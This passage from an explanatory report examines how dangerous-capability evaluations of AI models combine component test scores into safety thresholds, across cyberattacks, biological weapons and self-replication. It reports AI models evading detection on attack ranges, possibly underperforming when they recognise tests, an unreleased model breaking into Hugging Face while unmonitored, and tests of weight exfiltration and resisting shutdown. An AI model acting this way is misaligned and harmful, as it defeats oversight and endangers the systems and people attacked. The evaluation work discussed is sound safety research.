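| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated: attacking networks | 94% | 100% |
| Isolated: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
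| Isolated: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Zero Energy | No completions | Completed every finished run |

None of the simple rules predicts the CyScenarioBench result from the isolated scores. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the average rises from 77% to 84%, the minimum from 51% to 52%, and the product from 41% to 52%, while actual success more than doubles. A longer chain of steps would fit better. If an attack needed three network steps and three exploitation steps, GPT-5.6 Sol would complete it 51% as often as GPT-6 Astra, which is close to the observed ratio of 46%. Irregular doesn't report how many steps of each kind the scenarios contain, so this is only a possible explanation. GPT-6 Astra's overall success rate is higher than its 52% for evasion, so the scenarios can't all require evasion as difficult as in the isolated tasks, at least not with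 only one try.

Easy tests are another part of the explanation, because a score of 100% doesn't show how much harder a task the model could manage. On FrontierCyber, where models attack real software and hardware with no planted flaws, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The improvement was large even though these challenges have separate objectives instead of forming one long operation. Some of what looks like a special ability to carry out whole attacks may therefore be skill at individual steps that easier tasks couldn't measure.

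Irregular designed CyScenarioBench to test planning and recovery from mistakes as well as technical skill. *CyScenarioBench* describes three levels of testing: single tasks, sequences of several steps, and full campaigns with several possible routes. The environments include simulated employees whom a model can try to deceive, and monitoring tools that react to its actions. Irregular argues that tests of single tasks "underestimate operational risk" because models often do well on such tasks but fail to combine them, but missing those failures should make the tests overestimate the risk. They would underestimate it only if models could work around their weak skills, as Kimi K3 apparently did.

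### Networks without defenders

The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a route for the attacker to find. AISI concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Avoiding detection may be a required subskill in a real attack, but it doesn't affect the score on an undefended range. It was also the only skill that barely improved between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Irregular's tests of isolated skills. Gains on undefended ranges could therefore overstate gains against companies with good monitoring.

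Some AgentCyberRange networks have defences, including antivirus software, decoy services and a simulated defender that reacts to suspicious activity. When antivirus software deleted an AI system's malicious files, the system could often alter them and regain access. But the AI systems also repeatedly triggered decoys and left warnings in the logs, which might have ended a real attack. Sperisen and colleagues therefore recommend tests with active defenders, although these tests cost more and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

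Zero Energy removes some of the limitations of The Last Ones. According to AISI's December 2026 post about the results, Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route. AISI turned off the models' safeguards against misuse for the test. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

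The model succeeded in all 12 runs, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 74% but leaves little doubt that it can reliably take over this particular network. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra still couldn't break into fully hardened targets. Like the easier isolated tasks, Zero Energy now can't show which of the two Astra models is better.

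## How the choice of rule changes judgments about danger thresholds

A developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities has to turn the results into a yes-or-no decision about safeguards. Licensing bodies make the same kind of decision about people. For an exam with several parts, they can set a pass mark for the total (a compensatory rule) or require a pass on every part (a conjunctive rule).

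Suppose an exam has six parts, and a candidate needs a true level of at least 60 on each to practise safely. The score on each part has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The table gives the chances of passing for three candidates, of whom only the first should pass.

| True levels | Average of at least 60 | At least 60 on every part | Average of at least 60, and at least 50 on every part |
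|---|---|---|---|
| 65 on all six parts | 99% | 35% | 99% |
| 75 on five parts, 55 on one | Nearly 100% | 16% | 84% |
| 75 on five parts, 40 on one | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% | 2% |

Averaging the scores almost never fails the competent candidate, because errors on the six parts tend to cancel, but it also passes both candidates who have a gap. Requiring 60 on every part catches the gaps but wrongly fails the competent candidate about two times in three, because one unlucky score is enough to fail. Specialists in setting exam standards have long recognised this trade-off. The mixed rule in the last column detects the large gap well but the small one poorly.

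Resits make both candidates more likely to pass under the every-part rule. With up to three attempts at each part, the competent candidate passes 98% of the time, but the candidate with a true level of 55 on one part passes 40% of the time.

### When requiring every skill is lenient

Requiring a pass on every subskill is a strict rule for granting a licence but a lenient one for detecting danger. Licensing bodies mostly worry about licensing someone incompetent, and the rule protects against that. A developer testing for danger has more reason to worry about clearing a dangerous model. If the developer calls a model dangerous only when it passes a test of every required skill, a single unlucky failure is enough to clear it.

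Suppose a capable model has a 10% chance of wrongly failing each of six independent tests. If the developer flags only models that pass all six, it will flag this one with probability 0.9^6, or 53%, and wrongly clear it 47% of the time. The table compares this rule with some alternatives. It also shows how often each rule would flag a model that lacks one of the six skills, assuming the model passes that skill's test by luck 5% of the time.

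| What counts as dangerous | Capable model cleared | Model lacking one skill flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Passing all six tests | 47% | 3% |
| Passing at least five | 11% | 61% |
| Passing at least four | 2% | 92% |
| Passing all six, with two tries at each | 6% | 9% |

Allowing a second try works much better here than relaxing the rule, but it helps only if failures are independent. A model that failed because the testers gave it a broken tool will probably fail again. Shared causes also change the result in the first row. If one problem makes the model fail either all six tests or none, the developer wrongly clears it 10% of the time instead of 47%.

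Flagging the model that lacks one skill may not be a mistake at all. It depends on whether someone else could supply the skill.

### Warnings that come late

The problem of timing would remain even if the tests were perfectly accurate. Suppose an attack needs five skills, and a model's success rates on all five rise together over three generations.

| Generation | Each skill | Average | Product |
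|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.59 |

A developer who acts when the figure reaches 0.5 would act in the first generation if using the average, but not until the third if using the product. If safeguards take longer than one generation to build, starting in the third is too late.

The product is still the better estimate of how often the attack would succeed if the steps are independent. In this example it is the fifth power of the average, so the developer could get the same early warning by acting when the product reaches 0.03. Such a low rate is hard to measure, however, because ten attempts at the whole attack would have a 73% chance of producing no successes.

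A low success rate on whole attacks is a poor measure of how close a model is to being dangerous. A model with four skills at 0.9 and one at 0.05 has a product of 0.03, but raising the weak skill to 0.9 takes the product to 0.59. Its average before the improvement, 0.73, is a much better sign of how close it is.

### "And" and "or" in developers' frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. Anterola and colleagues compare the framework's wording with that of Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework and Anthropic's April 2026 policy. The table paraphrases five of the thresholds.

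| Threshold | Conditions | Structure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, cyberattacks | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Or |
| OpenAI, Critical, cyberattacks | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Or |
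| Google DeepMind, cyberattacks | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | One quantity |
| OpenAI, Critical, self-improvement | Is a superhuman research agent, or produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Or |
| Anthropic, AI research | AI progress doubles or looks set to, and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase | And |

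OpenAI joins its alternative conditions with "or", but each condition is hard to meet because it combines several requirements. To meet the first condition for Critical cyber capability, a model must both find and exploit flaws of every severity level in many hardened systems without human help.

The "or" mattered in 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, its then-unreleased model. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model had reached the threshold. Astra scored 100% on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. While being tested on a newer set of 20 flaws in Chrome's V8 component, it also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of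 a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

All of this evidence concerns finding and exploiting flaws. If the two conditions had been joined by "and", OpenAI would also have needed evidence that Astra could plan and carry out a novel attack from start to finish. Even the first condition left room for judgment, since it requires success on "many" critical systems and the expert assessments that OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. Under the framework, test scores inform the decision, but the company also makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence.

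The wording may change. In May 2026, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August the company was rewriting it. The September decision on Astra still used the two conditions from 2025.

A threshold defined as "A or B" is easier to reach and harder to rule out than one defined as "A and B". A developer can rule out "A and B" by showing that the model can't do one of them, but to rule out "A or B" it has to show that the model can do neither. If the developer is 90% confident that the model can't do A and 90% confident that it can't do B, its confidence that the model can do neither could be as low as 80%.

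Google DeepMind's threshold is based on expected harm and doesn't list skills. Expected harm depends on how many attacks there are, how often they succeed and how much damage they do, so many small attacks can make up for a low success rate. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore meet OpenAI's High threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's.

Having a threshold at all can matter more than its structure. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5, announced in April 2026, as High and introduced safeguards under its framework. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced the same month, completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network more often than GPT-5.5, but it triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy, which had no threshold for cyberattacks.

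### Trading speed against duration

Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold for AI research that all three companies could share. It is met when progress is at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. They reach this threshold by letting speed make up for duration. Five times the usual speed for three months produces 15 months' worth of progress, 12 more than usual. Twice the usual speed for a year also produces 12 extra months, so they treat OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds as equivalent.

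The final rule is conjunctive, though, and no longer allows this trade-off. A company that advanced at three times the usual speed for two years would gain 48 extra months of progress and never meet the threshold, but it would meet Anthropic's condition of doubled progress.

Anterola and colleagues applied their rule to Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Over about four months, progress was 2.7 times as fast as the earlier trend, well short of five times. This amounted to roughly seven months of extra progress, so under the rule that lets speed offset duration, the model was more than halfway to the threshold.

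### A floor at the first complete attack

Anterola and colleagues also propose a minimum standard for cyberattacks. A model would need stronger safeguards once its completion rate on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack, was distinguishable from zero. Testers would fix the number of attempts in advance and allow 100 million tokens for each. Anterola and colleagues prefer zero to a cutoff such as 5% because no model had completed the attack before 2026, and because whether a model has ever succeeded is harder to dispute than whether 5% is the right cutoff.

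The suggested test is whether the lower end of a 95% confidence interval is above zero. It is meant to prevent a single lucky run from determining the result, but one success is always enough to lift the lower end above zero. With one completion in ten attempts, the interval runs from 0.3% to 45%. If the test required the lower end to be above 5%, a model would need three completions in ten.

As the rule stands, the threshold depends largely on the number of attempts. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 40% chance of triggering safeguards in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 40. Regulators who adopted the floor would have to choose the number of attempts as carefully as they would choose a cutoff.

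A threshold that counts only complete attacks also gives little warning. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed half the steps on average but never finished an attack. The first models to finish one were announced two months later. Opus 4.6 would have reached a threshold set at an average of half the steps, although such averages have the weaknesses described in the previous section.

Anterola and colleagues partly address this by making the floor one level on a scale. A separate level covers finding and exploiting flaws automatically, and a model could trigger safeguards by reaching either. They cite a system of AI agents that found 203 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. That is enough to reach the separate level, even if the same agents could never take over a company's network.

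### Adding up harm

One missing skill can stop an attack, but it doesn't stop the other kinds of attack that a model could help with. Anterola and colleagues estimate the extra harm from a publicly available model as

extra harm per year = q_1 N_1 P_1 H_1 + q_2 N_2 P_2 H_2 + … + q_10 N_10 P_10 H_10

There is one term for each of ten kinds of attack. N is the usual number of attempts per year, q is the increase in attempts due to AI as a share of N, P is the chance that an extra attempt succeeds, and H is the average loss per success. For phishing, the assumed values are 80 million attempts a year, 20% more with AI, a 12% success rate and a loss of $10,000 per success, which multiply to $19.2 billion in added losses a year.

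P multiplies the success rates of the stages because the attacker must complete all of them. The terms are added because a company that loses money to ransomware does so whether or not someone else falls for a phishing email. Expected losses add up even if the attacks tend to happen together. The sum could count the same loss twice, however, when a password stolen by phishing leads to a ransomware attack. Anterola and colleagues recommend modelling such links in future versions.

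They use the completion rate on The Last Ones as P for two kinds of attack on large companies. This gives three totals.

| Complete attacks in ten attempts | Harm from attacks on large companies | Harm from all other attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $49.9 billion | $49.9 billion |
| 2 (GPT-5.5) | $6.0 billion | $49.9 billion | $55.9 billion |
| 6 (Mythos Preview) | $18.0 billion | $49.9 billion | $67.9 billion |

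Anterola and colleagues present these figures as illustrations. They chose the values for each kind of attack so that harm without AI would add up to $500 billion a year, an estimate that could easily be five times too high or half the true amount. They also assumed the same amount of help with phishing, fraud and simpler attacks in all three rows. A model that couldn't complete the range would probably help less with those too, so its $49.9 billion is likely too high relative to the other two figures.

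Even so, the table shows how differently the two rules treat the same models. The completion floor separates the first row from the other two. The harm total rises by only 12% between the first row and the second, and it is already about 50 times Anterola and colleagues' reference point of $1 billion. They argue that the floor is justified on its own because it marks the point at which models became able to complete whole attacks. That is reasonable, but it means the floor doesn't measure total harm. Most of the estimated harm comes from attacks that don't require the skills tested on the range.

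The judgment also depends on whether harm is added up across incidents. The $1 billion figure comes from a California law that covers damage from a single incident, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. In their model, only attacks that disrupt critical infrastructure or compromise systems on a national scale have an average loss of at least $1 billion. Together these account for about 0.003 extra successes a year, or one in nearly 400 years. Real losses vary around the average, so this rate somewhat understates the risk of a billion-dollar incident. Still, the assumptions that lead to $67.9 billion in harm a year lead to very few disasters of the kind the law describes. OpenAI sets a higher threshold for economic damage, defining severe harm as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

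### Arguing from a missing skill

Developers sometimes argue that a model is safe because it lacks a skill that a dangerous act requires. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to release. A developer can make this kind of argument in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this for cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways a model could cause harm, chooses test tasks to represent them, and uses the model's failures on those tasks to argue that the risks are acceptable.

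For a single missing skill, the argument has three premises:

1. Every route to the harm requires the skill.
2. The model lacks the skill, even with the best available tools and instructions.
3. No person, tool or other model will supply it.

If all three premises are true, the model can't bring about the harm. But the argument is itself conjunctive, because it needs every premise. If a developer is 90% confident in each premise, their confidence that all three are true could be as low as 70%. Reynolds cites a similar point from Kane, a specialist in test validity, that strong evidence for one part of an argument can't make up for weakness in another.

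The premises also have to be about the same system. If the second premise is based on tests of a model without internet access, it can't support a conclusion about a product that has it. In Reynolds's example, vendors advertised AI legal research tools as free of invented content because of how they had built them. Researchers later found invented content in more than 17% of answers. The vendors had inferred from the design that the finished product couldn't invent content, without evidence for that inference.

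#### Is the skill necessary?

A model that lacks a skill may reach the same end by another route, as Kimi K3 did when it took over AISI's network without being able to exploit V8. The developer has to show that every route requires the skill, both by searching for other routes and by letting models without the skill attempt the whole task.

#### Does the model really lack it?

A model that fails a test might succeed under other conditions. OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, because users may later find better tools or methods. To get closer to the true level, it tests versions of its models that rarely refuse dangerous requests, using the best supporting software available. If it plans to release a model's weights, it would also consider training the model further, since attackers could train it too. Some models may also deliberately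 do badly when they recognise a test. Under its framework, OpenAI should then either find a method that overcomes the problem or make a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

An inability argument needs an upper bound on the model's success rate, which takes a lot of evidence. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, an evaluator would need about 300 attempts, all failures, and even then the result would not show how the model would perform with better tools.

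OpenAI has already misjudged a limit of this kind. During testing in 2026, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model at the time because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

#### Could someone else supply it?

Most attackers don't rely on a model for everything. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training, so the assessment has to include that person's skills as well as the model's. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks refers to a model with tools.

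A model's lack of a skill protects only against people who also lack it and can't get it elsewhere. If 50 out of 1,000 would-be attackers already have the skill, the model may be dangerous when those 50 use it. The protection is strong if the skill is rare and slow to learn, and weak if people can buy it, as ransomware groups buy stolen login details.

Another AI system may also supply the missing subskill, as in the earlier example of two systems that divided an attack between them. The premise can become false when someone else releases a better tool, even if the developer's model hasn't changed. An inability argument therefore needs an expiry date, or a list of outside developments that would prompt a new assessment.

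### Hands-on knowledge and biological weapons

The dispute over biological weapons is largely about one supposedly missing skill. Anterola and colleagues divide the creation and use of such a weapon into six stages. The main obstacle at the first stage is information, which language models are good at providing. Several later stages require physical materials or tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn in a laboratory and find hard to put into words. The argument is that if models can't supply these, success remains unlikely however much information they provide.

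Some evidence supports this. In 2024 RAND researchers compared teams planning an attack with and without a language model and found no significant difference in how workable their plans were. In Anthropic's trials, Claude Opus 4 improved people's scores on laboratory protocols by a factor of 1.82. Opus 4.5 improved them by a factor of 1.97, just below the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning level. Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues warn that these trials were small, and that a model might have performed below its ability if it detected that it was being tested.

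On the other side, leading models scored about 52% on a test of practical troubleshooting in virology, compared with about 22% for human experts. Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute the premise that tacit knowledge is a barrier, arguing that current models can already guide people through demanding laboratory work. Other researchers have connected AI to smart glasses and robots that help with experiments as they happen. Anterola and colleagues stress that none of this shows that anyone could complete all the stages. They conclude that the barriers still hold but are weakening, so the reassurance is temporary and needs to be checked regularly.

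Anterola and colleagues think attackers could pass two of the six stages in several ways, so treating each of those stages as a single obstacle would make success look less likely than it is. They leave open whether these routes are real alternatives for people with little training, which is a matter of expert judgment.

The weakest-link argument also depends on confusing a low chance of success with a small change in that chance. Suppose attackers pass the first stage 20% of the time, and those who pass it complete the remaining stages 1% of the time. If a model raises the first-stage success rate to 80%, the overall chance of success rises from 0.2% to 0.8%. It is still low, but it has quadrupled, and so has the expected harm. Improving an early stage would make little or no difference only if attackers already passed it almost every time, or if a later stage were impossible for them.

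The choice of rule affects the trigger that Anterola and colleagues suggest for biological weapons. Safeguards would apply if experts' estimates implied that a model at least doubled the chance of success, with the improvement concentrated at the hardest stages. They add the second condition so that knowledge that models already have in abundance doesn't trigger safeguards. But doubling the chance of success at an easier stage doubles the overall chance just as much. To justify excluding that improvement, they would need evidence that few attackers fail for lack of information, and there have been too few attempted attacks to provide it.

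Given this uncertainty, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having reached its High threshold without definitive evidence that it had. Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4 and its lower threshold. Both companies required evidence that the model lacked the capability before they would treat it as below the threshold, and this requirement probably affected the outcome more than any rule for combining test scores.

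### Component tests of self-replication

Self-replication is another danger that people usually define as requiring several abilities at once. OpenAI describes it as a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist being shut down, acquire the resources to keep running, and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm. In 2025 OpenAI was still studying this ability and had not set a threshold for it.

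*RepliBench* (2025), a set of tests from AISI, divides self-replication into obtaining resources, copying the model's own weights out of the developer's systems, getting the copy to run on other computers, and keeping it running there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of success within ten tries on 15 of the 20 task families, but on only nine when given the hardest versions of the tasks. The models could rent computers and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running reliably.

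The researchers concluded that these models, now long out of date, didn't pose a credible threat of self-replication. A conjunctive rule supports that conclusion for a model acting alone. Under the third premise, though, some obstacles would be easier to overcome than others. Someone who wanted the model to spread could pass an identity check on its behalf in minutes. Keeping copies running for months takes continuous work, so a person's help would be more expensive and easier to notice.

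A score of 15 out of 20 is also hard to interpret, because its meaning depends heavily on whether the five remaining task families are alternative ways of getting money or are each the only way past an obstacle. To estimate how close a model is to replicating itself, evaluators would need to know which tasks can replace one another.

### Component tests as an early warning

Even when a test of one skill can't establish that a model is dangerous or safe, it can reveal progress in that skill long before a model completes a whole attack. Developers will miss that progress if they don't test the skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that existing tests focused heavily on exploiting flaws and too little on gathering information, avoiding detection and keeping access to a system. Anterola and colleagues report a similar gap for biological weapons, where no available test directly measures the delivery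 stage.

OpenAI uses automated component tests as the first of two steps. These tests have preset scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. If a model reaches those scores, or if the company's safety advisers want more evidence, experts can investigate in depth. If the model scores lower, the advisers may decide that no further work is necessary.

That last option makes the rule for the first step especially important, because a dangerous model that the first step misses may never be investigated. Suppose the detailed investigation catches 95% of the dangerous models that reach it. If the first step required a model to pass all six tests from earlier, only 53% of dangerous models would be investigated, and the company would catch 50% overall. Requiring only four passes would raise the overall share to 93%.

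The looser rule would also flag for investigation 92% of the models that lack one skill. Investigating these models is expensive, but far less so than applying full safeguards to all of them. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. A false alarm at the first step takes some expert time, and the experts can test models on the whole task, which component tests don't do.
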